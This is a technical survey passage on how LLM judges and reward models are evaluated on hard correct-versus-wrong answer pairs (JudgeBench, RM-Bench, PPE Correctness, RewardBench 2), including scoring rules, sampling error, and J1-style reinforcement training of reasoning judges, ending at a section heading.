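# Reasoning Judges and Generative Reward Models on Hard Correctness Comparisons

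## What a hard correctness comparison is, and how judges are scored on it

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the output of other language models. Usually it receives a question and two answers and picks the better one. In a correctness comparison, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so researchers can check the judge's choice against the facts. When the better answer is a matter of taste, they can only check the choice against what people prefer. Leading models of 2024 did poorly on hard correctness comparisons, and much of the research since then has been about whether judges do better if they reason at length before answering.

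A question from Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, shows where the difficulty lies. It asks for the domain of f(x) = tan(arccos(x²)), that is, all the real numbers x for which the expression has a value. Two worked solutions, both by OpenAI's GPT-4o, start out alike. They note that arccos(x²) exists only for x between −1 and 1, and that the tangent has no value at π/2. It remains to find the x for which arccos(x²) equals π/2. One solution sets x² = cos(π/2) = 0, removes x = 0, and arrives at the correct domain, [−1, 0) ∪ (0, 1]. The other removes x² = 1 and arrives at [−1, 1). Its stated reason is that arccos(1) = 0 and arccos(0) = π/2. Both facts are true, and they rule out x = 0. (It then drops 1 but keeps −1, which is a second slip.)

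A hard pair consists of two answers to one difficult question, one objectively correct and the other wrong in a way that the text does not make obvious. The two answers share the same headings and confident tone. Length doesn't help distinguish them either, since in the mathematics part of RM-Bench the detailed correct answers average 500 tokens (word fragments) and the detailed wrong ones 504. A programming pair from the same set is even harder to judge. The task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero. The wrong program calls Python's built-in rounding function and comes with a false assurance that this function treats halves as the task requires. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 14.5 becomes 14 instead of 15. A reader who doesn't know this may well take the wrong answer for the more careful one.

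*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 350 such pairs, deliberately makes the two answers in each pair similar by taking both from a single generator, the model that writes the answers. If the answers came from two generators of unequal strength, a judge could learn to recognise the stronger model's style and ignore the argument. Using one generator mostly removes that shortcut. Reasoning should help mainly because the judge then has to find the step where the solutions diverge and work out which version of it is correct.

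### The kinds of judge

Judges differ in what they compute. A scalar reward model reads the question and one answer, and outputs a single number. It never sees the two answers side by side. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability that the first answer is the better one:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

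Here x is the question, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training. People or automatic checks mark one answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected, and training then minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows.

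The score margins can be very small. Liu and colleagues gave one reward model three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" scored 4.47. The same wrong answer with an extra clause at the end scored 4.66. The formula converts these scores into a 50.2% chance that the correct answer beats the one-word corruption and a 45.5% chance that it beats the longer one.

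A verdict-only judge reads the question and both answers together and immediately names the winner. Tan and colleagues used a prompt that forbids any explanation and allows only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". A decision model is a verdict-only model that generates no text and returns a probability for each allowed label. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compares the decision model Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports no token probabilities for Astra, so users can't use them to see which verdicts are uncertain. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes escalation, which uses the probabilities to send only the doubtful pairs to a more expensive judge.

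A reasoning judge writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. In the notation of *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it maps a question x and answers a and b to a pair (t, y), where t is the reasoning text and y is the verdict. While writing t, the judge can redo a doubtful step, or solve the problem itself and use its solution as a reference answer to compare with both a and b. Because the model samples t afresh on each run, two runs on the same question and answers can end in different verdicts. Voting addresses this by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict.

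A generative reward model also reaches its score or verdict by generating text, usually a critique, but developers train it specifically to supply rewards. Many use reinforcement learning, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each sampled output against the others for the same prompt. Some generative reward models compare two answers, while others score one answer at a time, as a variant of J1 does on a scale from 0 to 10. The line between generative reward models and reasoning judges is blurry, and Tan and colleagues think the two fields are gradually converging. A verifier checks a single solution without comparing it to another.

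Developers use judges to rank models, to pick the best of many sampled answers to a question, and to provide the reward signal when they train new models. None of these uses strictly needs a judge when an answer key exists, since a short program can compare the final answer with the key. But *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points to tasks such as writing a long report, which can't be graded by checking whether a final answer is correct. To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need to know which answer is right, so they mostly test judges on questions that don't require one. A good score on hard pairs is therefore direct evidence about those questions, but only indirect evidence about the ones for which people want a judge.

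### Three comparison sets

Most of the evidence outside JudgeBench comes from three sets, all dating from 2024 or 2025. Researchers still use them. For example, *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) lists PPE Correctness and RewardBench 2 among its tests.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built PPE Correctness from five automatically checked benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and precise instruction following. It has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from one of four smaller models of the time (such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini). The pairwise test draws five pairs of one right and one wrong answer from each prompt, about 12,700 pairs in all. A baseline based on verbosity averages 46% on these pairs, a little worse than guessing.

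RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has three right and three wrong answers, and each set of three includes a short answer, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, and "hard accuracy" is the accuracy on those where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The best reward model in the original test reached 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons and 28.4% on the hard ones in mathematics, so when the wrong answer was more elaborate, the model chose it more often than the right one.

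RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the judge must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and has its own scoring rule. Only part of the set tests correctness in the sense used here. For example, the mathematics domain has 183 prompts, while safety has 450.

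The last point also applies to RM-Bench, where 441 of the 1,327 prompts concern safety and the right answer to these is often to refuse. An overall average on either set can therefore rise without any gain on hard pairs.

### Single-order and two-order accuracy

A judge that compares two answers must see one of them first, and many judges favor the first or the second position. There are two common ways to handle this in scoring. Single-order accuracy is the share of pairs the judge gets right when it sees each pair in one order. For two-order accuracy, the judge sees each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and a pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer both times.

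The two measures have different floors. Consider three judges that have no idea which answer is right:

| Guessing judge | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Wrong in both orders | Single-order accuracy | Two-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin at every showing | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Picks one answer at random and sticks with it in both orders | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

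(The 50% for the judge that always picks the first answer assumes that the right answer comes first half the time. If a set lists right answers first more often than that, and the tester never shuffles them, this judge gains from it.)

The same habits distort the scores of judges with some ability. Suppose a judge reliably gets 40% of the pairs right and guesses on the rest. Its single-order accuracy is 70% however it guesses. Its two-order accuracy is 55% if it guesses at random each time, 40% if it always guesses the first answer, and 70% if it guesses the same answer in both orders.

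Two-order accuracy equals the average of the two single-order accuracies minus half the share of pairs on which the verdict flips, so anyone who knows the flip rate can convert one score into the other. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) gives a flip rate of 16.3% on JudgeBench for the decision model Microsoft Decision-1, which puts its two scores about 8 points apart. Tan and colleagues report an extreme case. With the verdict-only prompt, the small model Mistral-7B chose the first answer in 624 of 700 showings, and its two-order accuracy was 7.43%. If its other 76 choices all went to the second answer, its average single-order accuracy was between 47% and 54%. It therefore scores about as well as a coin flip on single-order accuracy but far worse than one on two-order accuracy, though its underlying ability to pick the correct answer is about the same as a coin's.

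A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so order cannot affect it, and random guessing would score 50% under both rules. In JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues use 50% as the "random guessing" line for every kind of judge under the two-order rule. That line is right for scalar reward models, but a judge that reads both answers together would score 25% if it chose at random at each showing, so a score of 50% is considerably better than chance for such a judge.

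Xu and colleagues found that verdicts flip more often as questions get harder, and they take a flip as a sign that the judge is guessing. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) takes a similar view and reports pairs with unstable verdicts separately, because averaging the two orders would hide them. This seems right, but a consistent verdict is weaker evidence that the judge found the error, since it may have chosen the same wrong answer in both orders.

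Newer models still change some of their preferences when the order of the options is swapped. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four judges from the Claude and GPT families compared computer-generated scenes of hands handling objects, and swapping the order changed 11.7% to 20.0% of their preferences. That is not a correctness task, so the figures may not carry over to hard pairs. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which compared twelve systems with a fixed baseline, being shown first added 8.6 points to the win rate on average, and at most 25.

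JudgeBench counts a right verdict in one order and a tie in the other as correct, and two ties as wrong. A judge that picks at random among "A", "B" and "tie" would therefore score 33%, compared with 25% if it picked only between "A" and "B". *mimeo* (2026) notes that the chance level for consistency also depends on how often a judge calls a tie.

Published scores follow different rules, sometimes within one table. Whitehouse and colleagues report single-order accuracy, with the order chosen at random, for PPE Correctness and RM-Bench, and two-order accuracy for JudgeBench. In their results, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, scores 54.7% on PPE Correctness and 32.3% on JudgeBench. Random guessing would score 50% under the first rule and 25% under the second, so the model is about 5 points above chance on PPE Correctness and about 7 points above it on JudgeBench. The change of rule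 could therefore account for the whole 22-point drop, even if JudgeBench is no harder.

Papers can use the same test set but score judges by different rules. On JudgeBench, *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) runs its baseline judge once, in the original order, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* averages accuracy over both orders. Neither figure is directly comparable to a two-order score. On RewardBench 2, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties domain and shows the judge all four answers at once, whereas Malik and colleagues test each generative model with both that format and separate ratings, and report the better result.

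Even under the same scoring rule, a judge's score can depend on the prompt. The same Llama model scored 32.3% on JudgeBench in the J1 experiments and 40.9% in Tan and colleagues' own test, where it was prompted to write a reference answer first and allowed to call ties.

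## JudgeBench and the first reasoning models used as judges

JudgeBench came out in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, judged about half of the pairs correctly, and o1-preview three quarters. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, and OpenAI released o3-mini, which lets users choose between low, medium and high reasoning effort. Tan and colleagues included both in the version of the paper they published later that year. o3-mini reached 80.9% at high effort, and Tan and colleagues concluded that using more compute on each judgment was a promising way to improve judges. They based that conclusion on 350 pairs and on comparisons between quite different models.

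### Building the pairs

Tan and colleagues began with existing test sets that have answer keys. Their knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each. The reasoning questions, such as logic-grid puzzles, and the competition mathematics questions come from LiveBench. The coding problems are programming-contest tasks from LiveCodeBench.

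The JudgeBench researchers sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o, graded them, and dropped every question on which the answers were all right or all wrong. Each remaining question could supply a pair of one right and one wrong answer. For the knowledge part, they drew 100 questions from each of 14 subjects. GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to 347 of these 1,400 questions, and the researchers randomly selected 11 pairs per subject, for a total of 154. With 98 pairs in reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding, the benchmark has 350 pairs. (An appendix gives 46 for mathematics, but only 56 fits the total and the published percentages.) The researchers assumed that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

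Automatic grading can mark correct answers wrong. The MMLU-Pro prompt told GPT-4o to write its chosen letter five times, and a program searched for the repeated letter. On a question about jaw muscles, GPT-4o correctly argued for option I but then wrote "IIIIi", which the program couldn't read. If such an answer had been used as the wrong answer in a pair, a judge could have been scored correct just for spotting the typo. JudgeBench therefore also used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers and discarded those on which it disagreed with the program. This removed about 2% of GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro answers.

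The paper's example pair shows that a correct and an incorrect answer can differ in one small step. The question asks for the capacity of a noisy communication channel when the noise has power 1 and the output power may not exceed 2. Both answers use the right formula for the capacity in bits, ½ log₂(1 + S/N), where S is the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. One sets S = 2 and gets ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits. The other subtracts the noise power from the output limit, so that S = 2 − 1 = 1, and gets 0.5 bits, which is correct. Both do the arithmetic correctly, so to choose between them the judge has to recognize that the output includes the noise as well as the signal.

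Taking both answers from GPT-4o removes differences in style between generators, along with other shortcuts. A weaker second generator might make mistakes that are easy to spot. Judges also tend to favor answers written by their own model, but this bias can't favor either answer when the same model wrote both. Length doesn't help a judge pick the correct answer, since correct answers average 562 tokens and wrong ones 561. Some stylistic cues may remain, because a failed attempt can ramble or hedge more than a successful one.

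The drawback is that the pairs are especially hard for GPT-4o, because they come from questions it answered inconsistently. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time, likewise did much worse on pairs made from its own answers.

### The original scores

Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o two different prompts. The bare prompt allows only a verdict. With the longer one, taken from the Arena-Hard leaderboard, the judge must first write its own answer, compare both candidates with it, correct any mistakes, and then pick one of five labels, including a tie. The judge must also consider concision and creativity, which have no bearing on correctness. All the general-purpose models below except the first entry used the longer prompt. The scores are two-order accuracies in percent.

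| Judge | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | All (350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar reward model) | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| o1-mini | 58.4 | 62.2 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
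| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

Coin flips would score 25%, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than random guessing. The longer prompt added 20 correct pairs, but some of them may come from JudgeBench's lenient treatment of ties, since only the longer prompt allows ties.

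Writing more before the verdict didn't always help. In ChatEval, two copies of GPT-4o play different roles, discuss the answers for up to four turns, and then score them. ChatEval got 34.0%, well below GPT-4o with the bare prompt.

The five scalar reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%. The best one matched Claude-3.5-Sonnet, although it has only 27 billion parameters. The comparison favors the reward model somewhat, because it scores each response separately and so can't change its preference when the order of the responses is swapped. In coding, four of the five got exactly 21 of the 42 pairs right and the fifth got 23, which is about what guessing would give. But in mathematics, the best reward model did as well as o3-mini at low effort.

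GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet also wrote out an answer before judging, so the gap between them and the reasoning models is one between a fairly short worked answer and a much longer chain of reasoning. The two o1 models may also have exceeded the limit on output length that applied to the others.

The gains vary widely across the four categories. From GPT-4o to o3-mini at high effort, accuracy rises by 36 points in reasoning and 40 in coding, but by only 17 in knowledge and 12.5 in mathematics. In knowledge, o3-mini leads Claude-3.5-Sonnet by only 5 points, and DeepSeek-R1 is 3 points behind Claude-3.5-Sonnet.

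Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort produced similarly uneven gains across categories. The model judged 36 more pairs correctly at high effort than at low effort: 20 in reasoning, 7 in coding, 7 in knowledge and 2 in mathematics, where it already scored 84% at low effort. Because knowledge is the largest category, the 7 additional correct pairs raised accuracy there by only 4.5 percentage points, from 63.0% to 67.5%. At high effort, o3-mini still misjudged 67 pairs, 50 of them in knowledge.

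A likely explanation is that a logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so a judge that reasons for long enough can work out which answer is right. An exam question in law or anatomy may depend on a fact the judge never learned, and more reasoning won't provide it.

Wrong labels could also hold down the knowledge scores. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the choices of 114 models on several test sets, including 249 of the JudgeBench pairs. They flagged an item when stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to pick the answer labeled wrong. They flagged 14% of the knowledge pairs, 5% of the reasoning pairs, 7% of the mathematics pairs and 3% of the coding pairs. About a fifth of the flags across all their test sets were false alarms, according to GPT-5.4, which they used to check the labels.

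If every flag were right, a perfect judge would still score about 86% in knowledge, far above o3-mini's 67.5%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, got 93.1% of all 350 pairs right in a single order. Even if all its errors were in knowledge, it scored at least 84% there, also well above o3-mini. For the same paper, a person reviewed the 69 pairs on which GPT-6 Astra and the decision model JEV disagreed, without knowing the labels or which judge had given which answer. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and with JEV on one. Bad labels therefore explain little of the difference between a strong judge and a weaker one on this set.

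### Solving the question and judging the answers

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and a judge also has a correct answer among its two candidates. To test whether these advantages help, Tan and colleagues had four models without long reasoning answer the JudgeBench questions directly, and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges.

| Model | All: solving / judging | Mathematics: solving / judging | Coding: solving / judging |
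|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 / 56.6 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 64.6 / 64.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7 / 56.9 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 40.3 / 47.1 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 |

(The mathematics figure for Llama as a solver is a correction. The paper has 63.27% there and 67.86% in reasoning, but 63.27% isn't a whole number of questions out of 56. It is 62 out of 98, so the two entries have evidently changed places.)

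Overall, the four models rank in the same order at judging as at solving, and for three of them the two scores are within 2 points. This doesn't show that judging is as hard as solving, because guessing earns different scores on the two tasks. A judge that guesses gets 25%, while a random guess at a ten-option question is right 10% of the time and a random program almost never works.

It helps to work out what a judge would score if it did no checking at all. Suppose it solves the problem itself and picks whichever answer agrees with its own result. On the share s of questions that it solves, it is right in both orders. When its own result is wrong, one possibility is that the wrong candidate made the same mistake. The judge then picks that candidate both times, and its accuracy is s. If its result matches neither candidate, it has to guess, and it gets a quarter of those pairs right:

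$$s \;\le\; \text{two-order accuracy} \;\le\; s + \frac{1-s}{4}$$

For GPT-4o this range is 54.6% to 65.9%, and it scored 56.6%. Gemini's 47.1% is also within its range, and Claude and Llama scored less than a point below theirs. Judges that only solved the problem again would have done about as well as these four, so the overall scores are no evidence that seeing two finished solutions helped them much.

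Mathematics and coding differ from this in opposite directions. In mathematics all four models judged better than they solved, and GPT-4o and Gemini scored above the top of the range, so they probably did some real checking. But Claude's advantage as a judge was only three questions, and Llama's was one. In coding all four judged worse than they solved, by 6 to 16 problems out of 42. Claude wrote a working program for 88% of the problems but picked out the working program only 64% of the time. Solving a coding problem again doesn't show the judge which candidate works, because two correct programs can look completely different. The judge has to trace both candidates and find an input on which one of them fails.

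The test also excludes questions that GPT-4o always gets wrong. A judge might recognize a correct solution to one of these questions that it could never have produced, which would be the best evidence that checking is easier than solving. Tan and colleagues also did not run any reasoning model as a solver. If judging ability mostly follows solving ability, o1-preview may have judged better than GPT-4o simply because it could solve more of the questions.

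### Sampling error

With 350 pairs, some of the differences between judges could come from the luck of which questions got in. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a judge gets a share p of n pairs right, the standard error of its score, and the range that should contain its true accuracy 95% of the time, are

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$$

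For GPT-4o's 56.6% the standard error is √(0.566 × 0.434 / 350), or 2.6 points, which gives a margin of about 5 points either way. The margin for o3-mini's 80.9% is about 4. For a difference between two judges, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Applied to the published scores, this gives:

| Comparison | Lead in points | 95% margin | Larger than the margin? |
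|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview over GPT-4o | 18.9 | ±6.9 | Yes |
| o1-preview over Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 11.1 | ±6.7 | Yes |
| o3-mini high over low | 10.3 | ±6.3 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 over Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 8.9 | ±6.8 | Yes |
| o3-mini low over Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 6.3 | ±6.9 | No |
| o3-mini medium over low | 6.0 | ±6.5 | No |
| GPT-4o, longer prompt over bare prompt | 5.7 | ±7.4 | No |
| o3-mini high over medium | 4.3 | ±6.1 | No |

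These margins are probably too wide, because they treat the two scores as if they came from different sets of pairs. Miller recommends comparing the judges question by question, which usually narrows the margin because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If the judges get different results on m of the n pairs and one judge leads by D pairs, the margin is 1.96√(m − D²/n) pairs.

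The published tables don't give m, but each lead exceeds the margin only if m is small enough. Medium effort leads low effort by 21 pairs, which exceeds the margin if the two settings differ on at most 116 pairs. They would differ on about 137 if their errors were unrelated, but two settings of one model surely share many errors, so this lead is probably real. High effort leads medium by 15 pairs, which exceeds the margin only if m is 59 or less. Unrelated errors would make m about 118, and the actual value could easily be above or below 59.

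The usual formula fails for coding, which has only 42 pairs. At high effort o3-mini got all 42 right, so p(1 − p) is zero and the formula implies that there is no uncertainty. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that the usual intervals, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, were too narrow for small tests. Their paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For a perfect score, the lower end of that interval is n/(n + 1.96²), which is 91.6% for 42 pairs. GPT-4o's 59.5% in coding has a Wilson interval from 45% to 73%. The two models' intervals don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between their scores.

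Because high effort judged every coding pair correctly, it disagreed with the lower settings only on the pairs they missed, which were 7 for low effort and 3 for medium. If low and high effort were equally good, the chance that all 7 disagreements would favor the same setting is 2 × (½)⁷, or 1.6%. The same calculation for medium effort gives 25%, so its score of 92.9% is not statistically distinguishable from high effort's 100%.

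In the reasoning category, the 17-point rise from low to medium effort exceeds its margin of 11 points. In the knowledge category, the 4.5-point rise from low to high effort has a margin of 10.6, so it is compatible with no gain or with a gain of 15 points. Between low and high effort, reasoning gained 15.9 points more than knowledge, but this difference only slightly exceeds its margin of 15.2.

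Tan and colleagues also checked whether their set was large enough by enlarging the knowledge part from 154 pairs to 770. Six models kept the same ranking, though some scores moved by about 4 points. None of the six was a reasoning model, so the check doesn't show how much reasoning helps on knowledge pairs.

### Other differences between the models

The leads of o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 over Claude-3.5-Sonnet are too large to be luck, but they don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the models also differ in training data and methods, and probably in size. o1-preview's 18.9-point lead over GPT-4o is probably exaggerated as well, since the pairs are ones GPT-4o found hard. Claude is the fairer baseline, and o1-preview leads it by 11.1 points. o1-mini is also a reasoning model, yet it beat Claude by only 1.4 points and did worse in both knowledge and reasoning, so long reasoning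 evidently doesn't make up for all of a model's other weaknesses.

The three effort settings of o3-mini come closest to a controlled experiment, since the model and prompt stay the same. The results are good evidence that more reasoning helps this judge on logic puzzles and code. But o3-mini reasons at every setting, so they can't show how much of its 70.6% score at low effort depends on reasoning. Measuring that requires running the same model with reasoning on and off, as *To Jev or Not to Jev* later did with a small Qwen model.

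## J1 and J4R: training a judge to reason by rewarding correct verdicts

The reasoning models that did well on JudgeBench learned to reason mainly by solving problems. In 2025, researchers at Meta (J1) and Salesforce (J4R) trained models specifically to judge answers. The judge reasons about two answers and is rewarded for picking the right one, so nobody has to write example critiques for it to copy. The researchers also tested each model before training, which shows the effect of training more clearly than comparing unrelated models would.

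Meta's J1 judge has versions built on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which don't reason at length by default, and on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which does.

### The training pairs

J1 trains on about 22,000 pairs, about 17,000 of which use requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Most of these requests have no answer key, so a model rewrites the request into a related but different one and answers the new version well. That answer serves as the worse answer to the original request.

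In one example from Whitehouse and colleagues, the original question describes a table to the right of a bag and to the left of a box, with the bag to the right of the box. The better answer correctly says this arrangement is impossible. The altered question asks about the order bag, box, table, and its answer correctly says that order is possible. A judge can reject this second answer without solving the puzzle, because the answer relies on statements that aren't in the original question.

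The other 5,000 pairs come from MATH, a set of competition problems, and their worse answers are a model's incorrect solutions. These pairs are much closer to hard pairs, but they make up less than a quarter of the training set.

The recipe for the data comes from EvalPlanner, an earlier Meta judge. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) had the judge write an evaluation plan from the question alone, carry out the plan on both answers, and then give a verdict. For each pair of answers, they sampled five plans and carried out each one eight times, four times with the answers in each order. The judge first learned to imitate judgments with correct verdicts. It then went through two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which used pairs of judgments to make the one with the correct verdict more likely relative to the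 one with the incorrect verdict.

This training is offline because the judgments are generated before the round in which the model learns from them. J1 instead samples new judgments from the current model throughout training, so the model learns from the mistakes it still makes.

### From a verdict to a training signal

J1 samples five judgments of each pair in each order. A judgment earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in its group:

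$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here Rᵢ is the reward of judgment i, R̄ is the group's mean reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The result, called the advantage, is positive for judgments that training should make more likely and negative for those it should make less likely.

Suppose the judge samples 8 judgments and 6 are correct. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. Rarer outcomes get advantages that are larger in magnitude, so a single correct judgment among 8 would get +2.65. If all 8 judgments are correct or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the judge learns only from pairs on which its verdicts are mixed.

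Every token in a judgment receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a digression. For each token, training maximizes

$$\min\big(r_t \hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

where r is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the value used for J4R, a token in a correct judgment earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, which prevents a few lucky samples from changing the model too much in one step.

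J1 puts both orders of a pair into the same batch, which allows a stricter reward, given only when the judge picks the right answer in both orders.

The pointwise version of J1 scores one answer at a time and is trained without being given correct scores. It scores the two answers of a pair in separate runs, and both runs earn a reward of 1 if the right answer gets the higher score. A "multitask" version trains on both the pointwise and pairwise formats.

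### Lucky guesses

Because a verdict has only two possible values, a judge that guesses earns the reward half the time, whereas a model training on math problems almost never guesses the right answer.

If a judge finds the error in a hard pair in 20% of its judgments and guesses in the rest, it gives the right verdict 20% + 40% = 60% of the time, and two out of three rewarded judgments are guesses. GRPO reinforces the reasoning in those guesses just as strongly as the reasoning that found the error. If the judge can't find the error at all, 8 guesses will still include both right and wrong verdicts more than 99% of the time, so GRPO nearly always assigns nonzero advantages even though there is nothing to learn from the guesses.

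The effect of lucky guesses should roughly cancel out over many pairs, because guesses are wrong as often as they are right. Training can still move in the right direction, but it needs many more samples. Shortcuts are more of a worry. If tidier answers are right slightly more often, choosing the tidier answer earns more reward than guessing, and training will reinforce that habit too.

Under the stricter reward, the chance levels are the same as for two-order accuracy. A judge that guesses independently in each order is rewarded a quarter of the time, one that guesses the same answer in both orders is rewarded half the time, and one that always picks the first answer is never rewarded. In the example above, if the runs in the two orders are independent, the judge is right in both 36% of the time, and guesses still make up two thirds of the rewarded judgments. The stricter rule therefore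 discourages position habits but does little to identify the judgments in which the judge found the error. Some later methods also reward the reasoning itself.

### How much J1 improved

The table gives two-order accuracy on JudgeBench and single-order accuracy on PPE Correctness, in percent. "Distilled" models are Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

| Starting model | Version | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness |
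|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | Original | 32.3 | 54.7 |
| | Distilled from R1 | 30.5 | – |
| | EvalPlanner | 30.2 | 52.8 |
| | J1 | 42.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama, 70B | Original | 48.6 | 65.7 |
| | Distilled from R1 | 46.0 | – |
| | EvalPlanner | 56.6 | 70.2 |
| | J1 | 60.0 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Original, with reasoning | 70.8 | 66.5 |
| | J1, multitask | 71.4 | 76.8 |

On JudgeBench, J1 gained 9.7 points over the small Llama model and 11.4 over the large one. With 350 pairs, the 95% margin for such a difference is about 7 points, so both gains are probably real. But J1-70B still scored below the general reasoning models in the same test: OpenAI's o1-mini got 64.2%, DeepSeek-R1 68.9% and OpenAI's later o3 75.7%. (Tan and colleagues had R1 at 73.1%, another sign of how much the prompt and settings matter.)

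J1 training raised Qwen3-32B's JudgeBench score by only 0.6 points, or two more pairs judged correctly, a result Whitehouse and colleagues also reported on their 2026 conference poster. The simplest explanation is that the training mostly teaches a model to work through the question and check the answers against its own solution, which Qwen3 already did. In one sample judgment, J1 first works out that the correct sum is 105, then finds the addition error in the answer that gave a different sum.

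On PPE Correctness, however, Qwen3 gained 10.3 points. Part of this gain may come from an unusually low starting score. Before training, the model got 53.6% on the graduate-level science pairs, close to guessing, though it did well on JudgeBench under a stricter rule. If it often failed to give a readable verdict on those pairs, training could have raised the score just by fixing that.

On PPE Correctness, the 70B model gained 12.9 points in mathematics, the only subject in its training data with an answer key, but 4.7 in graduate-level science. J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask scored 76.8%, compared with 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a generative reward model trained on about ten times as many pairs.

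### Online and offline training

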